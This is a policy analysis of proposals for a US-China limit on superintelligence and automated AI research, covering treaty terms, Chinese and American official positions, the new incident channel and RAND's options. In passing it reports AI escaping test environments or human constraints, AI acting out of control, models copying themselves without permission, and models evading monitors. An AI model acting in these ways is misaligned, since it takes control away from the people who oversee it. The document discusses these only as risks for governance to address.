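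He recommends postponing the question. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. In extraordinary circumstances, a country could leave with four months' notice. The fastest frontier data centre took about that long to build, so members could respond in time if an outsider began building one.

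Finke suggests that limits placed directly on dangerous abilities might not need a condition for lifting them. A compute cap eventually needs raising because it also blocks harmless models, whereas a ban on AI that spreads copies of itself without permission could stay in force indefinitely. This would be an advantage of a narrow limit, but nobody has yet defined these abilities in a way that developers could not game.

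### What happens if the parties disagree

The draft agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest possible conditions for ending it, such as years of success in solving alignment problems, but its articles do not include them. The Executive Council can amend the agreement by consensus, and all members meet every three years to review it. The technical body can adjust details such as training thresholds, subject to the council's veto.

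A country can leave with 12 months' notice, but must first surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. It can still be attacked if it tries to build superintelligence after leaving. These terms protect the other countries, but they take away much of the sovereignty that Finke considers important. A country that wanted to leave to build better AI would have to give up the chips it needed, so it might cheat instead, or never sign.

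| Proposal | What would raise or end the limit | If the parties disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Finke | Members accept conditions that a new organisation proposes | The agreement ends after five years, unless members agree to extend it |
| Scher and colleagues | The Executive Council agrees to an amendment | The limit stays |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public support | The prohibition stays |
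| OpenAI | Developers show that they have enough safeguards | OpenAI has not specified |

Under Finke's plan, a country that wants the limit to end can refuse an extension, whereas under MIRI's, the United States or China can keep the limit in place by refusing an amendment.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Altman would let the limits rise with "confidence in safety measures" but does not say whose confidence would count. If the developers' own confidence is enough, they can raise the limits whenever they like. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

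The Statement on Superintelligence sets a stricter condition, but "broad scientific consensus" is also vague. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at all tasks. Suppose a treaty required a consensus that superintelligence was safe, and a later survey gave the same result. A government that wanted to lift the limit could call the 62% who did not see so large a risk a consensus, so the limit could be lifted without any change in experts' opinions. A government that wanted to keep the limit could insist on near-unanimity. That might never come, in which case the temporary limit would become permanent.

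The treaty could prevent this by stating in advance who chooses the experts, what questions they must answer and how many must agree. For example, it might require nine-tenths of a jointly appointed panel to estimate that the risk of catastrophe is below a stated figure. But the limit could still become permanent if the panel would not approve a superintelligent system without evidence from testing one, because the limit would prevent anyone from building one to test.

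## Chinese official and expert positions

An agreement to limit superintelligence would achieve little without China, whose best models are months behind the American ones. Chinese leaders regularly call for AI to be "controllable" (可控), but they have not publicly called for limits on its abilities or on automated AI research. Some Chinese scientists have called for both, while several Chinese companies are trying to build AI that improves itself.

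These speakers have very different amounts of authority. A speech by Xi Jinping sets policy. Ministries speak for the government, though they mostly repeat positions the leadership has already approved. An essay in a Party journal has the approval of the Party's editors, but that is far from a policy decision. Scientists and scholars may advise officials, but they can also say things that officials would not. Companies speak for themselves, and their audience often includes investors.

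### What the state means by control

In July 2026 Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai by calling for AI that is "safe, reliable and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控). He compared AI to a 千里马, a legendary horse that can run a thousand li (about 500 kilometres) in a day, and wanted it to run both fast and steadily. The state news agency Xinhua developed the comparison in a commentary, *从千里马之喻看人工智能发展与治理的辩证之道* (2026), and warned that a horse without reins could turn wild. The comparison fits safeguards better than a limit on capability, because reins let a rider control a horse without making it slower.

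Xi used similar language with Donald Trump in November. Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026) says he told Trump that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI "always under human control" (始终处于人类控制之下). A very capable AI could meet this requirement if people could still direct it, while a much weaker agent that escaped its test environment would violate it. If nobody knew how to control a superintelligence, the requirement would rule one out only if developers had to prove control before building it. The official account doesn't mention this burden of proof.

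Chinese officials also talk about control in senses that have little to do with runaway AI. The phrase 自主可控, roughly "self-reliant and controllable", describes chips and software that no foreign government can cut off. Chen Yixin, who heads China's main intelligence agency, reportedly warned that AI could pose an immediate risk to the Party's hold on power, according to The News International's *China’s spy chief reveals growing fears over AI’s impact* (2026). A government could address both concerns by making its own chips and censoring chatbots, and still let its laboratories use AI to design each new model.

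The government's main documents on AI safety do not set a ceiling on AI's abilities either. Most of the 13 points in the Global AI Governance Action Plan, which China issued in July 2025, concern innovation, wider use of AI, infrastructure and help for poorer countries. For safety, it calls for testing, stricter management of riskier systems and sharing information about threats between countries. The AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2024 covers more extreme dangers, including the possibility that AI might one day seek power and compete with people for control. The framework is guidance, and it recommends technical and management safeguards against these dangers. China quietly released an updated framework in September 2026, according to The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026).

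China already regulates particular AI services, such as recommendation algorithms and chatbots, and broader binding rules may follow. *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (November 2026), from the Chinese outlet ifeng, reports that the country's economic planning agency intends to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. That life cycle begins before release, so the standards could cover how a laboratory uses AI to train its next model, though it is not yet clear whether they will.

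MacCarthy also describes a move toward requiring the most capable Chinese models to be closed and available only to approved users. China already reviews AI systems before release to control the content they generate, and MacCarthy thinks it could easily adapt these reviews to safety. Closed models would make a future limit easier to enforce, but the policy would restrict access to models without limiting their capabilities. Despite this move, the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.

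### How the foreign ministry answered the slowdown calls

On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei's essay appeared, a reporter asked the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun about the calls for a slowdown. Guo replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" serve no one's interest, according to Xinhua's English report, *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Forlini (2026), in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, interprets this as a rejection of the whole idea of a slowdown.

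The Chinese version is less clear. Guo's phrase was 散播各种威胁叙事, literally "spreading various threat narratives". *中國外交部：散播各種威脅敘事只會干擾人工智能全球治理進程* (2026), from the Chinese service of the Russian news agency Sputnik (俄羅斯衛星通訊社), includes the reporter's question. It asked about both the call from Elon Musk and others for slower progress and their view that China's strength in AI could threaten American national security. Guo may therefore have been objecting to talk of China as a threat at least as much as to fears about AI. Either way, he did not endorse a slowdown, and he asked all parties to develop AI openly and inclusively.

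The ministry was more careful when American officials began to say "superintelligence" (超级智能) instead of "artificial intelligence" (人工智能). A spokesperson replied that China "respects" (尊重) the American wording and that the parties could discuss the matter further, according to 新华网's *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026). China has not adopted the term. In 杨 and 王's account of the November meeting, Trump wants cooperation on farm products, energy and *superintelligence*, while Xi talks about the safety of *artificial intelligence*. If one government uses "superintelligence" to mean AI in general, a treaty limiting only superintelligence would have to define the term so that both sides could know whether they had agreed to the same thing.

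### The *Qiushi* essay

The starkest official warning appeared on 16 November 2026 in *Qiushi* (求是, "Seeking Truth"), the Party's theory journal. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), 青原 (Qing Yuan, 2026) writes that frontier models already show signs of "escaping human constraints" (脱离人类约束). The article adds that during an intelligence explosion (智能爆发), AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, and might even "threaten human survival" (威胁人类生存). The byline gives no title or institution.

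English accounts usually translate 智能爆发 as "intelligence explosion", the standard term for runaway self-improvement. But some Chinese readers take it as the looser "intelligence burst", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). The word 爆发 can describe a volcanic eruption or the outbreak of a war, but also a sudden surge of energy. Another term, 智能爆炸, uses the ordinary word for a bomb going off. On the looser reading, the essay warns about very rapid progress from any cause. The context somewhat supports the stronger reading, because 青原 has already described AI as able to improve through "autonomous iteration" (自主迭代) and advanced agents as showing signs of "continuous self-evolution" (持续自我进化). The difference matters for a limit on automated research, since self-improvement is the source of the danger only on the stronger reading. The words about human survival are clear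 on either reading.

The essay's remedies are much milder than its warning. It calls on countries to draw "uncrossable safety red lines" (不可逾越的安全红线) without specifying what they would forbid. It also calls for better tools to detect risks, for early warning and emergency response systems, and, in the same words Xi used three days later, for AI to remain under human control. But it would leave industry room to experiment and let each country choose how to regulate. Cooperation would begin with subjects that arouse little suspicion, such as weather warnings, disease monitoring and disaster relief, so a limit on superintelligence would be among the last things negotiated.

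Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. jacquesthibs reports this judgement but notes that some people may read the essay as the journal's own view and not as a shift in policy. The two readings are compatible, because Sheehan's is about what the Party will print and the other is about what the government will do. The editors would hardly have printed this warning if the leadership considered the idea absurd or a foreign trick.

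So far there is little sign that policy has changed. Xi's remarks to Trump included the phrase about human control but did not mention an explosion or human survival. The journal's website, 求是网, repeated the warning word for word on 27 November in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), so the wording was probably deliberate. But the website was only promoting its own journal's essay. Similar language in a speech by Xi, a law or a new version of the safety framework would be much better evidence of a change.

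### Scientists and policy experts

Chinese scientists have asked for more than their government has. Chinese and Western researchers signed the 2024 Beijing statement, which set a red line against AI improving itself without human approval and assistance. The Chinese signatories included Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the technology company Baidu. The statement also proposed that a country's access to global markets should depend on an international audit of whether its rules met international standards. The *Qiushi* essay defends each state's right to choose its own rules, so the Party would probably find this audit harder to accept than the red line.

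At a later dialogue in Shanghai in July 2025, Chinese and Western scientists asked for verifiable red lines and for developers to give safety assurances before deploying powerful systems. That October, Yao and Zhang signed the Statement on Superintelligence. Their signatures are the clearest Chinese support for a narrow limit, because the statement calls for a prohibition. Both signed as individuals, so their signatures commit nobody else. Neither is a dissident, and Xi wrote to Yao in 2024 to praise his work in science and education.

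Interest in the subject extends beyond the few scientists who sign international letters, and other scholars have brought parts of the discussion into official settings. Xue Lan, who heads Tsinghua's institute for the international governance of AI, has taken part in the dialogues. In July 2026 he discussed the risks of AI and China's responsibilities with People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper. In the newsletter Pekingnology's translation of the interview, the headline is a question about what to do when AI challenges "human agency" (人主体性). A month earlier, the Fudan University report *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (Yang, 2026) had addressed artificial superintelligence (ASI) by name. Its contributors included people from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and the national institute that develops electronics standards.

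Many policy experts start instead with the question of who gets to define the danger. A commentary from Tsinghua CISS, the university's centre for security and strategy, observes that the American emphasis on "existential risks" from frontier models makes American companies both the source of the danger and essential partners in controlling it. It contrasts this with the Chinese position that AI safety is a "global public good", which a few countries should not monopolise. In line with that position, the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* proposes a system centred on the United Nations. The argument about who benefits from a warning doesn't show that the warning is false, but it helps explain why a plan drawn up by Anthropic would meet suspicion in Beijing whatever it contained.

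Jia and Wang (2026), in *Governing AI before it governs us*, propose starting international cooperation with technical safety standards, which they call the "lowest common denominator among states". Under their proposal, AI could help identify risks and design rules, but people would set the objectives and make the final decisions. Common standards could eventually provide the tests needed for a ceiling on AI capabilities, such as an agreed way to check whether a model evades its monitors. However, governments could agree on the tests and still disagree about whether to ban models that fail them.

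### Companies that want AI to improve itself

Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer also known as Z.ai, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", jacquesthibs reports. Zhipu co-founder Tang Jie considers recursive self-improvement a critical path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people across most mental tasks. But he also warns that it would create new risks for human oversight, according to *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026). Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", which suggests he sees it as an obvious next engineering step.

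In June 2026, *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) described Chinese developers trying to catch up with Anthropic in self-improving AI. Three months later, researchers from leading Chinese universities and technology companies published "The Last AI Built by Humans", a report that sets out five stages towards AI that improves without human intervention (CNA, *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*, 2026).

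AI that improved itself without any human intervention would clearly cross the Beijing red line. Zhipu's plan is harder to judge. Somebody at the company would presumably approve the training run, but "fully" self-training leaves little room for human assistance. Zhipu also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Companies that sign promise to set thresholds for severe risks and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they can't keep its risks below them. The promise is voluntary and each company chooses its own thresholds, so it would rule out a self-training model only if Zhipu decided that the model was too dangerous.

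jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies are "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled". In other words, they take general AI seriously as a goal but don't yet think much about AI that far surpasses people. There is good evidence for the first half. A leaked transcript from an investor meeting in May 2026 showed that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is committed to building AGI, according to Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*. Martin Chorzempa, an economist whom Thompson interviewed, adds that Moonshot has the same goal and that other companies have told investors about their hopes for recursive self-improvement.

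The second half is too sweeping. Johnson (2025) quotes Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, calling AGI a certainty and ASI the "ultimate goal" (终极目标). But Wu was also promoting a company that sells the computing power this would require, so the quotation may reflect Alibaba's marketing more than its expectations. A company can also want superintelligence without believing that it might escape human control, which is the belief that would make a ceiling attractive. These companies express that belief much less often than Anthropic or OpenAI do.

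Part of the difference may come from how Chinese researchers expect AGI to develop. Many of them expect AI to improve itself gradually by acting in the physical world, especially through robots, whereas Americans more often imagine a sudden explosion driven by software. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, describes both views and suggests that each reflects the resources the country already has. China has a strong robotics industry but too few advanced chips, while the United States has plenty of chips but less manufacturing. Someone who expects the slower path may see little need for an urgent limit. A limit designed for software research might also miss self-improvement that happens through factories and robots.

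The Chinese state's ambitions are hard to read partly because 通用人工智能, a term in its 2017 AI plan, can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, such as one model that does many jobs. Foreign readers could reasonably choose the weaker meaning in 2017, but ChinaTalk argues that this reading no longer works because the 2026 Five-Year Plan lists 通用人工智能 separately from general-purpose large models. If so, official policy now encourages AGI. An earlier ChinaTalk piece, *An anon asks the question*, presented the dispute as a debate between a believer, who pointed to a decade of commitment from China's leaders, and a sceptic, who doubted that China was pursuing AGI with much focus or urgency. The new plan supports the believer's view that China is aiming for AGI, but doesn't settle how fast it is moving toward that goal.

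Chorzempa also describes Chinese laboratories as "fast followers" that hope to build on American work on alignment and security. This strategy makes sense for a company that expects to stay slightly behind. If American laboratories slowed down to solve these problems first, their Chinese rivals could benefit from the solutions. But a Chinese company that took the lead, or automated its research before the Americans had found solutions, would have none to copy.

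### The fear of a frozen lead

Chinese commentators object to a slowdown mainly because they suspect that it would keep the United States ahead. In an article by Qi (2026), *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua argues that American companies want their rivals to slow down because their own lead is getting harder to keep. Ma expects no company to actually slow down, since each wants the others to do so while it continues. Li Yong, a trade researcher, calls the warnings about runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments have not produced an overwhelming advantage.

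The Global Times, which published these comments, is a Party-owned tabloid that can choose experts who suit its line, and neither man speaks for the government. But people outside the state media give similar accounts. Babic, a professor at the University of Hong Kong, told Forlini that Amodei's essay was an attempt "to hang on to a vanishing market lead". Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told The News International that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies, because it regards AI as a matter of sovereignty. Amodei added to the suspicion by calling in the same essay for tighter controls on chip exports to China and for action against Chinese laboratories that train on the outputs of American models.

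Whether a limit would freeze the American lead depends on the kind of limit. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and both countries would otherwise progress at the same rate.

| Arrangement | What happens to the six-month lead |
|---|---|
| Both countries stop where they are | It lasts as long as the stop does |
| Both continue at half speed | The difference in ability stays the same, but China needs 12 months to cover it instead of six |
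| Only the United States slows to half speed | It disappears after 12 months |
| Both may advance to the same fixed ceiling | It disappears once China reaches the ceiling |

The Chinese objection is therefore strong against a halt or an equal speed limit, but much weaker against a fixed ceiling above both countries' present models. The ceiling would stop the leader first and let the follower catch up. It would also suit a country with fewer chips, which could use them in its factories and hospitals instead of in a race to superintelligence.

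Even if Chinese models matched American ones under the ceiling, China might still be behind. American companies could run many more copies of an equally capable model, and their larger data centres would let them move ahead again if the ceiling later rose or collapsed. Tight export controls could also keep China from reaching the ceiling for years. The controls would then be limiting China while the ceiling limited the United States in name only. A Chinese negotiator might reasonably ask for access to chips in return for accepting a ceiling.

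China also has a reason to want limits on automated research in particular, because it could widen the American lead. If American laboratories doubled their pace while Chinese ones did not, a six-month lead would become an 18-month lead after a year. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has already roughly doubled in pace. Automated research also favors whoever has the most chips for experiments, which for now is the United States. But Chinese companies may hope that self-improving AI will let them catch up by making better use of the chips they have. If they are right, a limit would take away one of their best chances to overtake American companies.

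Beijing's choice may depend most on whether it believes that winning the AI race would bring a decisive advantage. Sheehan told Thompson that Xi sees AI as a technology that helps many industries at once, and that China's leaders judge each new development without assuming that AGI is close. Sheehan himself doubts that superintelligence would give either country a decisive strategic advantage. If Chinese leaders agree, being a few months behind does them little harm, and they have no strong reason to admit foreign inspectors to their laboratories. If they come to expect an intelligence explosion, they will have more reason to fear both losing the race and the race itself. Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, cites Chinese experts who already fear the race itself and warn that even a "winner" could not escape AI's risks.

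In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, the law professor Salib (2026) accepts that China will not sign a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and therefore wants the United States to be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. The threat might make refusal less attractive, but it could also confirm Ma and Li's suspicions. George Chen, a partner at the consultancy The Asia Group, told Forlini that China "does not need U.S. permission to accelerate or decelerate" its investment in AI. Pressure seems more likely to work if the deal also offers China a way to catch up, such as a common ceiling with looser chip controls, but Amodei's plan would keep those controls tight.

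## American positions and what the two governments have agreed

The US government has not publicly asked China to accept a limit on superintelligence, and it has not imposed one on American companies. In autumn 2026 it obtained voluntary safety promises from the largest AI companies and agreed with China to keep talking. A bill drafted in Congress would go further than these steps.

### The White House accord

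At the end of September, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to make them binding. Amodei says the accord also encourages the whole industry to take steps similar to Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators.

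None of these commitments limits how capable a model may be or how much AI research it may do. If auditors found that Claude was leading half of Anthropic's research, the company would not have broken any of them. The accord could still make a later limit easier to enforce, because outside auditors would already have some of the access they would need.

The accord's title is misleading because Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026) reports that he ordered federal agencies to adopt the name. He thinks the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

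In June, the US government used export law to restrict who could use Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and the more capable Mythos 5. This is the closest it has come to restricting a model for being too capable. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that the government later lifted the order on Fable 5 but still allowed only approved American users to have Mythos 5. The order did not stop Anthropic from training a stronger model.

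### Trump's statements

Trump's tone changed during the autumn. On 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay, he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'...*, September 2026). He also called them a "sick conspiracy" to help China (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Three weeks later he set up an AI task force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'...*, October 2026).

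In early November, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed...*, November 2026). On 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) meeting in Shenzhen, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations...*, November 2026). Xi called for the two countries to cooperate on safety at the same meeting (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026; Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

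These remarks are fairly consistent if Trump cares mainly about staying ahead of China. In September he attacked warnings that he thought would help China, and in November he accepted guardrails that would not. He might also accept a limit that bound both countries. But he did not mention a ceiling on AI's abilities or a restriction on AI that improves itself in any of these remarks.

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, also objects to international control. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes his warning that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". He would almost certainly reject an international inspectorate like the one in MIRI's draft. He might object less if the two governments monitored each other with their own satellites and intelligence agencies.

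### The growth limits in the SAFE AI Act

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals in Congress. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow and would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

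This would let the government limit how fast AI improves without capping how capable it can become. It could also restrain automated AI research without having to define it, because a company that may improve its models by only a certain amount each year gains less from having AI do the research faster. The government would still need a reliable scale for measuring improvement.

Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. If the growth limits are among them, AI could change a great deal before the limits were used. If time horizons doubled every 3.6 months, they would double five times in 18 months, and a 27-hour horizon would grow to about 860 hours, or five months of full-time work.

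Trump would also have to sign the bill, though strong AI legislation has become much more likely since the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, according to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026). Such a law would not bind China, but it would make an American promise to slow down more credible, because the government would have clear legal power to make companies comply.

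### The September agreement

Before the autumn, the two governments had agreed in principle to talk about AI. After Trump visited Beijing in May, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that the leaders wanted an intergovernmental dialogue (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a narrower aim of sharing best practices so that "nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models".

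Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September produced two results on AI. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a communication channel for incidents. The passage, which The Korea Times quotes in full, does not mention any limits.

Bessent had worked on the channel in talks with Chinese officials the weekend before, and the United States had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security. But Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. Some people compare the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow.

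Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, suggests that a near miss led to the channel. It cites a CNN report that American military analysts used a chatbot that spring to assess a Chinese cargo ship, and that it wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear weapons parts bound for Iran. Aircraft were already in the air when a senior analyst reread the assessment and stopped the boarding. Neither government has linked this case to the channel. The case shows that an ordinary AI mistake can cause a dangerous incident without superintelligence.

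The same commentary identifies a dispute over who decides that an incident is a serious threat to national security. It cites a British organisation, CLTR, which recorded 306 cases of AI acting out of control in July, or about 10 a day. If officials reported every case, the important ones would be hard to find. But a government that chose what to report could leave out incidents that embarrassed it or revealed a secret project.

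The Chinese list of results, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), describes the same dialogue and channel in almost the same words, but always uses the term "AI". The White House had announced that both leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" instead, but the Chinese list does not mention this agreement.

The governments also disagree about where the talks should lead. On 28 September a foreign reporter asked Guo Jiakun whether the new mechanism reflected American thinking more than Chinese. According to Sputnik's Chinese service, Guo replied that the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI, but that China was willing to keep talking to the United States. China therefore wants a global system that Kratsios rejects. The two governments can still exchange warnings, but this disagreement would matter if they tried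 to extend a limit to other countries.

### What the leaders said in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) adds that the two leaders discussed superintelligence with strong interest but did not define it.

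The next day, Bessent described a more specific understanding in a CNBC interview, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as saying that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". He added that it should not be autonomous "for major military actions". These rules differ, because a ship's defences that shot down an incoming missile automatically would break the first but might not break the second.

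Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026) reports that the understanding on human control of military AI appeared in no written statement after the talks. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how it would work. Even if it were put in writing, it would restrict only how armed forces use AI, so a military could build a superintelligence and comply by having an officer approve its major decisions.

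| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology (September) | Both leaders agreed on "super intelligence" | "AI" throughout |
| Dialogue (September) | Next exchange by November | Next exchange in November |
| Communication channel (September) | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| General principle (November) | Trump: "joint guardrails", without details | AI "always under human control" |
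| Military AI (November) | Bessent, in an interview: humans always involved | In no written statement from either government |

### How far this is from a limit

A narrow limit needs a shared definition, a threshold, a way to inspect and a response to breaches, and the two governments have agreed on none of these.

| What a limit needs | What the governments have | What they would still have to agree |
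|---|---|---|
| A definition | Two names for AI in general | What counts as superintelligence or automated AI research |
| A threshold | A channel for undefined "incidents" | A measurable level or a forbidden practice |
| Inspection | Whatever each side chooses to report | A right to check those reports |
| A response to breaches | A way to complain | What happens if the complaint is justified |

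The channel is also designed for reporting things that go wrong, but a limit has to stop even projects that may be going well. A company that trained a superintelligence without any accident would have no incident to report. To make the channel more useful for a limit, the governments could agree to report certain developments before they caused harm, such as a model that copies itself without permission or a laboratory whose research suddenly speeds up.

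### What experts expect from the talks

Wagman's proposal for agreed warning signs would turn the channel into something like this. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst whom MacCarthy and Schonander quote, also thinks the governments could move from crisis management to defining red lines for AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, autonomous military escalation and the theft of models. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants safety agreements that place some constraints on Chinese AI development and "modest constraints" on American capabilities.

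The Cold War offers some encouragement that better communication can lead to limits. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963. In 1971 they agreed to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation, and in 1972 they signed their first treaty limiting nuclear missiles. But each side could already count many of the other's missiles by satellite, so they did not need better communication to see what a limit covered. AI research is much harder to observe.

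MacCarthy and Schonander consider even Triolo's plan too ambitious for the next phase. They want technical experts to meet regularly and exchange ways of testing models and reducing risks, with no bargaining. Red lines might come later, once the two sides trust each other a little more. MacCarthy and Schonander blame the failure of a 2024 meeting in Geneva partly on who attended. The United States sent technical experts, but China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the conversation moved to politics and trade.

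They borrow the word "parallel" for this approach from Matt Sheehan. Each government would adopt a safety measure because it found the measure useful, whether or not the other did the same. Their example is the 2024 statement in which Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, since neither side's restraint depended on the other's.

Parallel action could work well for testing and containment, which protect a country even if its rival neglects them. It is much less promising for a limit that puts a country at a disadvantage if its rival doesn't adopt it too. In a prisoner's dilemma like Gan's, each country will pause only in exchange for the other's pause, and parallel action excludes such a bargain. It could produce a narrow limit only if each government came to fear its own automated laboratories more than falling behind.

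Expectations for the summits were low. ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) calls the Washington meeting "short on breakthroughs". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* agrees, but reports that analysts valued the new working groups as a possible way to keep disputes from escalating.

### RAND's advice to keep options open

RAND advises the United States not to commit to one policy yet, a strategy it calls "Freedom of Action" (summarised in Clark 2026, *Import AI 473*). Because nobody knows how the approach to superintelligence will go, RAND wants the government to spend money now on abilities that would be useful under several policies. These include tools for monitoring frontier AI and its computing power at home and abroad, technology for verifying possible agreements, regulators with the necessary expertise, and emergency plans.

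RAND describes seven possible strategies for the United States. It could try to dominate AI, develop superintelligence jointly with China, or prepare for superintelligence through voluntary commitments and incident reporting. It could seek a verifiable global halt above certain thresholds, or stop its own frontier development and prevent other countries' programmes, by force if necessary. It could also rely on markets and fast progress or, if everything else fails, build protected settlements where some people could survive. A narrow limit would be a global halt with thresholds high enough to leave ordinary AI alone.

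The choice depends on five uncertainties:

- how close AI is to becoming too dangerous to be worth its benefits
- whether people and advanced AI can coexist stably
- whether countries can cooperate to restrain development
- whether one country can gain a decisive advantage
- whether governments can suppress domestic or foreign AI programmes

A negotiated narrow limit makes the most sense if the danger is fairly close and governments can cooperate. If the danger is far away, they can put off the limit. If they can't cooperate, the only option left is coercion, which works only if they can suppress each other's programmes.

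RAND's advice is sensible for verification technology, which takes years to develop and would help with almost any agreement. But waiting also removes options, because nobody can recall open-weight models after their release, and breakout time shrinks as computing power accumulates. A government that tries to keep every option open for three years may no longer be able to adopt a narrow limit.

Clark thinks American policy mostly resembles the strategy of relying on markets and fast progress. He compares it to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its brakes. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which supports more regulation, and he wrote this just before the accord and the Washington summit. The accord adds some safety measures, but they are voluntary.

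### Chip controls as leverage or obstacle

Amodei wants to coordinate with China while "holding the line on export controls". The main argument for doing both is that a larger lead gives American companies more room to slow down. If controls halved the pace of Chinese progress, American companies could halve theirs without losing their lead. Some evidence suggests that the controls have a large effect. Chinese laboratories have been using Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, and a US rule now requires licences for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026) reports that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, though a longer gap does not necessarily mean half the progress.

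That rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (November 2026). The main objection to chip controls is that they make China more suspicious of safety limits, and the timing illustrates this. The controls also encourage smuggling and Chinese chip production, and both make it harder for outsiders to count China's chips. But licences and sales records help inspectors find chips that companies buy legally.

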